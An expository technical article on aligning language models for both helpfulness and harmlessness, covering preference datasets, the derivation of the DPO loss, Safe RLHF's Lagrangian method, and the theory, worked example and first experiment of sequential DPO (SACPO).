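# Direct preference optimisation one objective at a time: combining helpfulness and harmlessness in language models

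## Two kinds of preference and two ways to train on them

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF fits a separate scoring network to the same pairs, then trains the language model by trial and error to earn high scores. Developers use both methods for alignment, which here means turning a model that has learned to continue text into an assistant that behaves as people want.

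People want at least two things from an assistant. A helpful answer does what the user asked, accurately and completely. A harmless answer does not assist a crime, abuse anyone or otherwise put people at risk. These aims conflict when a user asks how to make drugs, though not when the question is about French verbs. The original form of DPO uses only one preference label for each pair of answers, even when one answer is more helpful and the other more harmless.

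### One prompt, two rankings

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the conflict with the prompt "How to become a serial killer". Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks. Response B follows the instruction more completely and has a better structure. An annotator is right to pick B when judging only helpfulness and A when judging only harmlessness.

If the dataset has a single column, "better", the annotator has to decide how to weigh completeness against safety, and the data doesn't record that decision. Two people who agree on every fact about the two answers can still choose opposite labels because they weigh safety differently. The label "A beats B" doesn't show whether A won because it was safe, short or polite, and a model trained on many such pairs may learn to refuse in general. Training on "B beats A" rewards the model for complying with a murderer. A developer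 who later wants a more cautious model can't recover the two separate judgements from the one label.

Some evidence suggests that the single question is also harder to answer consistently. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label the responses from their first training round both ways. Workers agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, against 61.65% on a single overall preference. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the labels when workers answered separate questions, but below 80% when they gave only the overall preference. The gains in agreement are moderate, given that two people choosing at random agree half the time. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) also used separate questions in *BeaverTails*, but they report agreement of 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, about the same as Dai and colleagues got with the single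 question. So the stronger argument for separate labels is that they keep information that a single label discards.

### Datasets that keep the labels apart

Ji and colleagues built BeaverTails, a dataset from Peking University, in two stages. In the first, annotators checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime, and marked the answer "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of them. In the second, annotators saw several answers to one prompt, with the safety labels attached, and ranked them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The harmlessness ranking had to place safe answers above unsafe ones. The larger release has 16,851 prompts, 333,963 annotations of 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs (several people judged the same pair), and 361,903 comparisons under each criterion. Annotators marked 44.64% of the answers safe.

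Dai and colleagues used the same two-stage scheme for their own data, collecting three to six answers per prompt and comparing every pair. Each pair appears in both a helpfulness set and a harmlessness set, possibly with the order reversed. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) documents the dataset of the same name, which comes from the same line of work and also has one ranking of each pair per criterion.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF data separates the two qualities differently, by prompt. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of conversations for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one set, workers made ordinary requests for help and chose the more helpful of two replies at every turn. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* reply. Three rounds of collection gave about 118,000 helpfulness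 comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, with no pair labelled for both.

The difference in design affects what "helpful" means in each dataset. The BeaverTails questions come from red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its failures, and many come from the conversations described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). "Helpful" in BeaverTails therefore mostly means helpful to someone asking a provocative question. Ji and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to synthesise methamphetamine. A detailed, accurate recipe counts as both helpful and extremely harmful. In HH-RLHF, the helpfulness labels come from people who wanted help writing an email or talking through a decision.

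How strongly helpfulness and harmlessness conflict also depends on the dataset. Bai and colleagues found that a scoring model trained mainly on one of their two sets did much worse than chance on the other, as one would expect if the labels favour refusal on red-teaming prompts and compliance on ordinary ones. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant correlation between their helpfulness scores and the safety label, plausibly because their annotators were told to ignore harm when ranking for helpfulness. If so, the labels are close to independent, and many pairs have an answer that is both more helpful and safer. However, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the HH data, reports that a classifier rated 19% of the outputs in the harmless BeaverTails conversations unhelpful.

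Bai and colleagues' workers marked the *more harmful* answer as the "winner", and Dai and colleagues' harmlessness set does the same. Anyone who runs DPO on harmlessness has to make sure that the safer answer is the preferred one, or the model will learn to favour the more harmful answer.

### From comparisons to an optimal policy

Both training routes start from the same model of how people choose. Write x for a prompt, y for an answer, and π(y|x) for the probability that the language model gives answer y to prompt x. Seen this way, the language model is a *policy*. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer has a hidden score r(x,y), and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends on the gap between the scores:

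P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives a preference probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can show which answer is better but not whether either is good enough. This matters below because Safe RLHF needs a threshold.

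Given a score, one might simply train the policy to make it as high as possible. The trouble is that any learned score is reliable only for answers like those it was fitted on, and a policy that pursues it without limit can drift away from them. RLHF therefore charges a price for leaving a frozen *reference policy* π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this training step. The objective is to maximise

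E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average is over prompts and over answers drawn from π. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets the price: a small β permits large changes.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Divide the objective by β and flip its sign, so that the task is now to minimise the average of

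log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β = log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β))]

The expression under the fraction bar is almost a probability distribution over answers, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z(x), the normalising constant:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution,

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x), averaged over prompts. The second term does not involve π at all. The first is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π_r. So π_r is the optimum: take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each answer by exp(r/β), and rescale.

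A smaller β makes the optimal policy favour higher-scoring answers more strongly. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and the first scores one point higher. With β = 2, the optimal policy gives the first answer a probability of 62%. With β = 0.5, it gives 88%. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the second answer's probability is almost zero.

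### The DPO loss, and where the constant cancels

Nobody can use that formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. The central step in DPO is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(x,y) = β · log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

so the score of an answer follows from how much more likely the optimal policy makes it than the reference policy does, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Now take a pair from the data, with y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between their scores:

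r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = [β · log(π_r(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) + β · log Z(x)] − [β · log(π_r(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + β · log Z(x)]

Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the two copies of β · log Z(x) are identical, and they cancel. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Replacing the unknown optimum π_r with the policy in training, π_θ, and asking for the parameters θ that make the observed preferences most likely gives the DPO loss:

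L_DPO = −E[log σ(β · log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

with the average over the pairs in the dataset. This is an ordinary classification loss, and minimising it requires no sampling from the model. The quantity β · log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plays the part of the score, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the *implicit reward*: the fine-tuned policy, read against its reference, doubles as a scoring model.

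Each gradient step pushes the log probability of y_w up and that of y_l down, with a weight of β · σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). At the start the policy equals its reference, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of β/2. A pair that the policy orders correctly with an implicit reward gap of 2 has a weight of 0.12β, while a pair that it gets wrong by the same gap has a weight of 0.88β. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer loses probability faster.

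In theory, DPO finds the same policy as RLHF if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the reference policy gives every answer some probability, and the policy can be any probability distribution over answers. None of these conditions holds exactly for a real network trained on a finite set of pairs. The derivation shows that the two methods have the same optimal policy, but not how close each comes to it in practice. The DPO loss also accepts only one preference per pair, so a developer with two sets of labels has to do something extra. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), for example, run DPO twice in succession in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*.

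### Training against explicit reward models

The older method uses separate networks for the score and the policy. A *reward model* is typically a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers fit it to the comparisons by minimising −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), which is the DPO loss with an explicit score in place of the implicit one. With two sets of labels, they fit two reward models.

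The policy then trains by reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The current policy writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores the finished answer, and each token (a word or piece of a word) incurs a KL penalty for diverging from the reference policy. Another network, the *critic*, predicts the score, and PPO makes tokens more likely when the result is better than predicted. PPO also limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability. This is online training because the current policy writes the answers, whereas standard DPO trains offline on a fixed set of answers.

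Multi-objective RLHF extends the recipe in the most direct way, by adding up the scores. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, write the general form, which for two objectives amounts to maximising

E[(1 − w) · r_help(x,y) + w · r_harmless(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

for a weight w between 0 and 1. The developer fixes w before training, and each value of w needs its own reinforcement learning run. Repeating the run across many values gives a set of models that approximates the *Pareto front*: the models that nobody can improve on one objective without losing on the other. Dividing the formula by 1 − w shows that one unit of harmlessness then counts for λ = w/(1 − w) units of helpfulness. This λ is the *safety weight*, and w = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1.

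Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, asks the developer for a limit on harm and lets the training find λ. It scores harm with a *cost model*, C(x,y), in which higher means worse, so the harmlessness score is −C. For a limit to make sense the cost needs a fixed zero, and comparisons cannot supply one, since they reveal only gaps. Dai and colleagues get it from the safe and unsafe labels. For a pair with the more harmful answer y_h and the safer answer y_s, the cost model minimises

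−log σ(C(x,y_h) − C(x,y_s)) − log σ(s_h · C(x,y_h)) − log σ(s_s · C(x,y_s))

where s is +1 for an answer marked harmful and −1 for one marked harmless. The first term is Bradley-Terry again. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, as though each answer had also met an imaginary opponent sitting exactly on the border. (DPO on harmlessness pairs makes no use of these extra labels, because its loss contains nothing but gaps.)

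The ideal would be a policy whose every answer has a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues consider that hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and constrain the average instead. They maximise the expected reward subject to

J_C = E[C(x,y)] + d ≤ 0

with d as an adjustable safety margin. In their first round the average cost had to stay at or below 0, and in the second and third at or below −3. An average can hide a good deal: a few dangerous answers may disappear among many very safe ones. Later work has tried to tighten this part. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists one successor that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

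To solve the constrained problem, Dai and colleagues use PPO-Lagrangian, which turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable price. The policy minimises −J_R + λ · J_C, where J_R is the expected reward, and λ moves during training by the rule

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · J_C

with α as a step size. While the average cost is above the limit, J_C is positive and λ rises, so safety counts for more. Once the policy is inside the limit, λ falls and helpfulness regains weight. With α = 0.04, λ = 1 and an average cost two points over the limit, one update takes λ to about 1.08. Working on the logarithm keeps λ positive throughout, and a running average of recent costs stands in for the true expectation. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) carries the same rule over to multimodal models.

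One detail of the implementation brings the two reward-model methods closer together than their descriptions suggest. Dai and colleagues divide the combined loss by 1 + λ and put half of the KL penalty into the reward and half into the cost. Worked through, this means that at any moment the policy is maximising

r/(1 + λ) − λ · C/(1 + λ) − (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

which is the weighted sum of multi-objective RLHF with w = λ/(1 + λ). If λ settles down, then Safe RLHF is multi-objective RLHF with a weight that the training chose. What the developer supplies is a tolerable average cost, and whether that is easier to specify than a weight depends on how well the cost model's numbers track real harm.

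### How many models sit in memory

The methods differ considerably in which models must be in memory at once. DPO needs the policy and its reference. Because the answers are fixed, a developer could in principle compute the reference's probabilities in advance and not keep it in memory. PPO needs both, plus a model to score the answers and a critic to estimate the expected score. Safe RLHF estimates expected reward and expected cost separately, and the count below gives each its own critic, although a shared critic with two outputs would save one network.

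| Route | Networks during policy training | Of these, in training | Scoring models fitted beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one objective | 2: policy, reference | 1 | 0 |
| RLHF with PPO, one objective | 4: policy, reference, reward model, critic | 2 | 1 |
| Multi-objective RLHF, two objectives | 5: policy, reference, two reward models, critic | 2 | 2 |
| Safe RLHF | 6: policy, reference, reward model, cost model, two critics | 3 | 2 |

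In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the reward and cost models were the same size as the policy, about 7 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each network takes roughly 14 gigabytes, so two take 28 gigabytes and six take 84 if the critics are equally large. Each network being trained also needs memory for gradients and optimiser state. A second DPO run for a second objective adds training time but no networks, because the policy from the first run can serve as the reference for the next.

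## Why a second objective can be added to an already aligned policy

Wachi and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a second DPO run on harmlessness pairs reduces the helpfulness learned in the first run only as much as is needed to meet the safety requirement, even though it uses no helpfulness labels. With the right coefficient in the loss, the second run ends at exactly the policy that joint training on both objectives would have found. They call the method SACPO, after the paper's title. The proof is short and mostly reuses the closed-form optimum derived above.

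### The constrained problem

Write g(x,y) for a harmlessness score, where higher means safer. It is the negative of the cost C in Safe RLHF. Wachi and colleagues define two quantities for any policy π,

R(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

G(π) = E[g(x,y)]

and look for the policy that maximises R(π) subject to G(π) ≥ b. The first quantity is the usual helpfulness objective, and the threshold b is the average safety that the developer demands. Safe RLHF's limits of 0 and −3 on the average cost correspond to b = 0 and b = 3.

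As in Safe RLHF, the limit applies to the average and not to each answer. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) uses the same relaxation, and even *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) enforces safety only in expectation, so all the guarantees in this section hold only on average.

### A price in place of a limit

Safe RLHF turns its limit into a price, and the same device works here. The Lagrangian is

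L(π,λ) = R(π) + λ · (G(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose the developer picks π to maximise L, and an opponent then picks λ ≥ 0 to minimise it. If the policy misses the threshold, G(π) − b is negative, and the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the policy meets the threshold, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = R(π). The developer's best choice is therefore the policy with the highest R among those that meet the threshold, which is also the solution to the original problem.

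The game is easier to solve when the opponent moves first. Once λ has a value, the constraint is gone, and since λ · b doesn't depend on the policy, the developer only has to maximise

E[r(x,y) + λ · g(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is ordinary alignment with a composite score. But the developer moves second in this version of the game, which is generally an advantage, so the developer might get a higher value than in the original. *Strong duality* means the two values are equal. There is then a multiplier λ* at which the unconstrained problem has the same solution as the constrained one.

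Strong duality holds here if some policy π̄ exceeds the threshold b by at least a margin ξ > 0, so that G(π̄) ≥ b + ξ. This is the *Slater condition*. Wachi and colleagues consider it mild, because a model that refuses anything doubtful will usually satisfy it, even if it is useless. The same condition bounds the optimal Lagrange multiplier above by Λ = [R(π*) − R(π̄)]/ξ, where π* is the solution of the constrained problem. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a similar proof for the Safe RLHF problem. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, rely on strong duality for a variant in which the new policy has to beat the reference policy's average safety by a set margin.

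Wachi and colleagues warn against fixing λ at a convenient value. A wrong λ gives a policy that is too harmful or needlessly cautious for the chosen b. In some constrained problems even λ* isn't enough, because several policies tie for the maximum and some of them break the limit. The KL penalty prevents such ties, because each λ has a single best policy when β > 0. That policy is also the best one for a threshold equal to the average safety it reaches. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes the gain as reducing a search over all possible policies to a search over one number. Setting λ = 0 gives back training on helpfulness alone. The theorem below takes λ* as known, and finding it is a separate problem.

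### The joint optimum as a reweighted policy

At the price λ*, the composite score is r + λ*g, and the closed form from the DPO derivation gives the optimum directly:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp([r(x,y) + λ* · g(x,y)]/β) / Z_joint(x)

The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, exp(a + b) = exp(a) · exp(b), so this splits into

π*(y|x) = [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)] · exp(λ* · g(x,y)/β) / Z_joint(x)

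The part in square brackets is the reward-aligned policy π_r, the optimum for helpfulness alone, before rescaling. It equals π_r(y|x) · Z_r(x), where Z_r(x) is the normalising constant of the helpfulness problem. Hence

π*(y|x) = π_r(y|x) · exp(λ* · g(x,y)/β) / Y(x), with Y(x) = Z_joint(x)/Z_r(x)

This is Wachi and colleagues' Theorem 1. It has the same form as the closed-form solution for a single objective: a reference policy, reweighted by the exponential of a score. Here the reference is π_r, the score is g, and β/λ* stands where β stood. So π* is also the policy that maximises

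E[g(x,y)] − (β/λ*) · KL(π ‖ π_r)

A second route to the same result shows where the helpfulness labels went. The closed form lets us write r as β · log(π_r/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put that into R(π), and π_ref drops out:

R(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π_r) + β · E[log Z_r(x)]

The last term is the same for every policy, so the helpfulness reward minus the penalty for leaving the original reference equals a constant minus the penalty for leaving the reward-aligned policy. The second run does not need helpfulness labels because its reference policy already encodes them.

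To get a loss, solve Theorem 1 for g and take the gap between a safer answer y_s and a more harmful answer y_h to the same prompt. The term with Y(x) cancels, just as Z(x) did before, and the Bradley-Terry model gives

L = −E[log σ((β/λ*) · log(π_θ(y_s|x)/π_r(y_s|x)) − (β/λ*) · log(π_θ(y_h|x)/π_r(y_h|x)))]

with the average over harmlessness pairs. This is the DPO loss with π_r in place of π_ref and β/λ* in place of β. A large λ* makes the coefficient small, which allows the second run to move further. Plain sequential DPO, with the same β in both runs, amounts to λ = 1.

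Du and colleagues derive the same loss differently. They write the harmlessness comparisons in terms of the joint optimum and the original reference, which leaves the unknown helpfulness score r in the formula. They then replace r with the implicit reward of a helpfulness-trained DPO model. The resulting loss contains four log ratios against π_ref, but π_ref cancels and the loss simplifies to the expression above.

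The threshold b affects this loss only through λ*, so a developer who guesses λ chooses a trade-off with no particular guarantee that the policy will meet b. The preference pairs can't supply a threshold because they give only differences in score. This is one reason Huang and colleagues state their constraint relative to the reference policy.

Theorem 1 also covers a model that somebody else has already aligned, since its log ratio to an earlier model can serve as the implicit reward. But the β used to align a downloaded model is often unknown, so λ is too. With a second-step coefficient of 0.05, λ is 2 if the first β was 0.1, but 0.2 if it was 0.01.

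### An example with three answers

Suppose a user asks a dangerous question and the model can give only three answers: harmful detail, safe partial help or a refusal. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their helpfulness scores are r = (2, 1, 0), their harmlessness scores are g = (−2, 1, 1), and β = 1.

The helpfulness run multiplies the three probabilities by e², e and 1, then rescales them. Harmful detail is the most helpful answer in this narrow sense, so its share rises from 50% to 78%. The harmlessness run, with λ = 1, multiplies the new probabilities by e⁻², e and e. After rescaling, harmful detail falls to 15% and safe partial help rises to 68%.

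Joint training uses the composite score r + g = (0, 2, 1) and starts from the original reference. The unscaled weights are 0.5, 0.3 · e² = 2.217 and 0.2 · e = 0.544, which sum to 3.260. Dividing by this total gives 0.153, 0.680 and 0.167, the same policy that the two separate runs produce.

| Policy | Harmful detail | Safe partial help | Refusal | Average r | Average g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
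| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.30 | −0.50 |
| After the helpfulness run | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 | 1.74 | −1.35 |
| Then harmlessness, λ = 0.66 | 0.333 | 0.535 | 0.131 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Then harmlessness, λ = 1 | 0.153 | 0.680 | 0.167 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Then harmlessness, λ = 2 | 0.009 | 0.796 | 0.195 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

The second run's implicit reward can be used to check that it has learned the right thing. With λ = 1, the log ratio to the helpfulness-trained policy is log(0.680/0.173) = 1.37 for safe partial help and log(0.153/0.784) = −1.63 for harmful detail. The gap is 3.0, which equals the difference between the two responses' harmlessness scores.

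Safe partial help and refusal are equally safe, so the harmlessness run doesn't change their relative probability. Partial help was 1.5 times as likely as refusal under the reference policy and about 4.1 times as likely after the helpfulness run, and this second ratio stays the same for every value of λ. In theory, then, the second run shifts probability from less safe to safer answers without favouring refusal itself, and it keeps the helpfulness ranking among equally safe answers.

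The policy in the λ = 0.66 row solves the constrained problem with b = 0. Always refusing has an average safety of 1, so the Slater condition holds with ξ = 1. Always refusing has R = −log 5 = −1.61 and the optimum has R = 1.08, which gives an upper bound on λ* of about 2.7, well above its actual value of 0.66. Because the limit applies only to average safety, the λ = 0.66 policy meets it while giving harmful detail a third of the time.

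No finite λ brings the share of harmful detail to zero, because an exponential is never zero. An answer that starts with zero probability also stays at zero. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes that KL-regularised alignment only reweights answers that the base model already supports. If the reference policy had given safe partial help a probability of zero, neither run could have introduced it, and all the added safety would have come from refusals.

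### Order, choice of divergence and further constraints

In theory, the two runs produce the same final policy in either order, because multiplication doesn't depend on order. In the example with λ = 1, running harmlessness first gives probabilities of 0.047, 0.572 and 0.381. The helpfulness run then changes these to 0.153, 0.680 and 0.167, the same result as in the other order. Each objective must keep its own coefficient, β for helpfulness and β/λ for harmlessness, whichever comes first. The models after the first run are very different, which matters if training stops there.

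Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, prove a more general version while working on a different problem, how to credit each dataset for its share in a model's behaviour. Their proof covers DPO and other losses built on the same log ratios. The key step is that such a loss depends on the policy only through its log ratio to the reference. Whatever the reference, then, the ideal log ratio for a given dataset is the same, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Each dataset adds its own fixed amount to the log probability of an answer, and the amounts add up in any order. It follows that one could train a helpfulness model π_r and a harmlessness model π_g separately from the same π_ref and combine them afterwards:

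π*(y|x) ∝ π_r(y|x) · π_g(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

In the example, this gives the same three probabilities again.

All of this depends on using the *reverse* KL divergence as the penalty, averaged over answers from the policy being trained. With this penalty, the optimal policy weights each answer by an exponential of its score, and only an exponential turns a sum of scores into a product of weights. Wachi and colleagues state that Theorem 1 holds for no other divergence.

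With the *forward* KL divergence, which averages log(π_ref/π) over answers from the reference policy, sequential training gives a different result from joint training, and the result depends on the order of the objectives. The optimal policy is β · π_ref/(μ − score), with μ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. In the example with λ = 1, joint training would give harmful detail a probability of 20%. Training for helpfulness first and harmlessness second would give 22%, and the opposite order would give 46%.

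Adding more constraints is no harder in principle. With safety scores g₁ to gₙ and multipliers λ₁ to λₙ, the optimum is proportional to π_r times a factor exp(λᵢ · gᵢ/β) for each constraint. A developer would train once per constraint, using the previous model as the reference and β/λᵢ as the coefficient. The Slater condition becomes more demanding because a single policy has to clear every threshold. For example, a model that refuses everything would pass a limit on harm but fail a limit on needless refusals.

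Wachi and colleagues mention political bias, gender bias and a lack of diversity in the answers as possible constraints. Lack of diversity doesn't quite fit, because the derivation treats g as a fixed score for each answer, whereas diversity depends on the policy.

### How errors grow

Real training works with estimates of r and g from finite data, and with some λ̂ in place of λ*. Wachi and colleagues' Theorems 2 and 3 put limits on the damage. Both combine the errors for an answer into one quantity,

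Γ = (error in r) + λ* · (error in g) + |λ* − λ̂| · B

where B is an upper limit on the size of the scores. Theorem 2 bounds how far the trained policy falls short of the best achievable R. Theorem 3 bounds how far its average safety falls below b, provided that the policy meets the threshold according to the *estimated* safety score. In both bounds the errors come multiplied by exp(2Γ/β), averaged over the answers of the ideal policy.

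With β = 0.1 and a total error of 0.5, this factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The policy divides scores by β before exponentiating, so an overestimate of 0.5 can make an answer e⁵ ≈ 148 times too likely relative to others. The normalising constant can be wrong by the same factor, and multiplying the two gives e¹⁰.

A bound of this size guarantees nothing in practice. If the error in the safety score is 0.1 and the total error is 0.5, Theorem 3 allows the average safety to fall about 2,200 points below the threshold, even though the shortfall cannot exceed 20 when scores range from −10 to 10. Reducing the factor to e, about 2.7, would require a total error of 0.05. An error of that size in a score gap changes the predicted preference rate by about one percentage point at most, and few datasets determine preferences that precisely for every answer.

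A small error in the safety score doesn't have to be catastrophic, despite the exponential in Theorem 3. In the proof, Wachi and colleagues first bound the shortfall by the safety score's average error on the *trained* policy's own answers. If the score is right to within 0.1 on those answers, the shortfall is at most 0.1. The exponential enters one step later, when they rewrite that average as one over the ideal policy's answers because they don't know in advance how the trained policy will answer. This is a good reason to measure safety on the finished model's own outputs.

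Du and colleagues keep the average of the policies that their algorithm produces, and their bound has no exponential in 1/β. The bound can come arbitrarily close to zero with enough data and enough rounds of adjusting λ, but only if the data cover the answers of both those policies and the ideal policy. It also contains the number of all possible prompt-answer pairs, which is so large for a language model that the bound gives no useful guarantee for a particular model either.

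They also object that Wachi and colleagues' method needs λ* in advance, and that the gap between λ* and λ̂ "can be unbounded". Wachi and colleagues require λ̂ to lie between 0 and Λ, so the gap is at most Λ. But Λ has ξ in its denominator, so it can become very large when even the safest policies meet the threshold by only a small margin.

The bound in Theorem 2 is loose even when training is perfect. If every score is perfect and λ̂ = λ*, the trained policy is the ideal one and the true shortfall is zero, but the bound is still λ* · (B − b). In the three-answer example, with λ* = 1, B = 2 and b = 0.54, that is 1.46. More data can tighten the bound but can't bring it to zero.

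### What has to hold

Theorem 1, like the derivation of DPO, assumes exact optimisation over all possible policies. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that for a real network the problem becomes non-concave in the parameters, and the proof of strong duality doesn't automatically carry over. Any error in the first run also passes into the second, because the second run uses the resulting model as its reference.

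An exact optimum must exist. Tamine and colleagues assume that the loss has a finite minimum, which determines the policy's log ratios up to a term for each prompt. If annotators always prefer a refusal to a bomb recipe, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' log ratios grows, so there is no finite minimum.

The error bounds, though not Theorem 1, also assume linear rewards, meaning that the true scores and their estimates are weighted sums of the same fixed features of the prompt and answer. Wachi and colleagues motivate this assumption with the linear last layer of an ordinary reward model. SACPO has no such layer, however, and the implicit reward of a network whose internal features change during training need not be linear in any fixed set of features. One of the constants in the bounds is also large, because it contains e^B, which is already about 150 for scores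 of up to 5 points.

Finally, the preference data must be varied as well as numerous. In the bounds, uncertainty about an answer is large when its features differ from anything the pairs compare. If annotators only compared refusals against answers with harmful detail, the harmlessness run would learn that difference but have no direct evidence about safe partial help. Wachi and colleagues allow the two datasets to have different prompts, but the theorem needs both scores to be right on the same prompt. The helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF come from ordinary requests, so the first run's helpfulness scores for answers to dangerous questions are largely extrapolated.

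## The two-step procedure and its first test

SACPO turns Theorem 1 into two ordinary fine-tuning runs. A developer needs a starting model π_ref, one dataset per objective, a coefficient β for the first run and a coefficient β/λ for the second. The procedure then goes as follows:

1. Choose a loss that fits the format of the helpfulness data, such as DPO for ranked pairs.
2. Train π_ref on that data, with a frozen copy of it as the reference policy and β as the coefficient. The result is π_r.
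3. Test π_r on helpfulness, and redo the run if the result is poor.
4. Choose a loss that fits the format of the harmlessness data.
5. Train π_r on that data, with a frozen copy of π_r as the reference policy and β/λ as the coefficient.

The objectives can also come in the opposite order. Wachi and colleagues count the test between the two steps among the method's practical advantages, because a developer who finds a problem at that point has to repeat only one run.

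The second run uses only the model from the first, so the two datasets can have different prompts, sizes and annotators. This suits a collection like HH-RLHF, where no pair has both a helpfulness label and a harmlessness label. A developer can also skip the first run by downloading a model that someone else has made helpful.

### Good and bad labels in place of pairs

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but many products collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) can use such labels. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

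KTO starts from the same implicit reward as DPO, here written h. It compares h with a reference point ν = β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), which is the average implicit reward of the policy's own answers. The loss for one answer is

w₊ · (1 − σ(h − ν)) if the label is "good"

w₋ · (1 − σ(ν − h)) if the label is "bad"

where the weights w₊ and w₋ set how much each kind of label counts. At the start of training h and ν are both zero, so every answer costs half its weight. Once a good answer's implicit reward is 2 above the reference point, the cost is down to 0.12 of its weight.

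For the second run, Wachi and colleagues replace π_ref with π_r and β with β/λ, as they do for DPO. They consider this valid for KTO, but the theorem fits KTO less well. Suppose a share p of annotators would call an answer good, both weights are 1, and ν stays fixed. The expected loss is then p + (1 − 2p) · σ(h − ν). If p is above one half, the loss keeps falling as h rises, whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. KTO thus learns whether most annotators would call an answer good, while the theorem requires a finite score for how good it is.

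### The experiment on Alpaca-7B

Wachi and colleagues copied the conditions of Safe RLHF as far as they could. They started from the same model, a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The reproduction answers both harmless and harmful requests. They trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which contains more than 30,000 pairs.

They tried four sequences: DPO on helpfulness then DPO on harmlessness, DPO then KTO, KTO then DPO, and DPO on harmlessness then DPO on helpfulness. The first run used β = 0.1 for helpfulness or β = 0.01 for harmlessness. For the second run they tried β values of 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. With helpfulness first, these correspond to safety weights λ of 10, 4, 2 and 1. Each run went through the data three times and took about an hour on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

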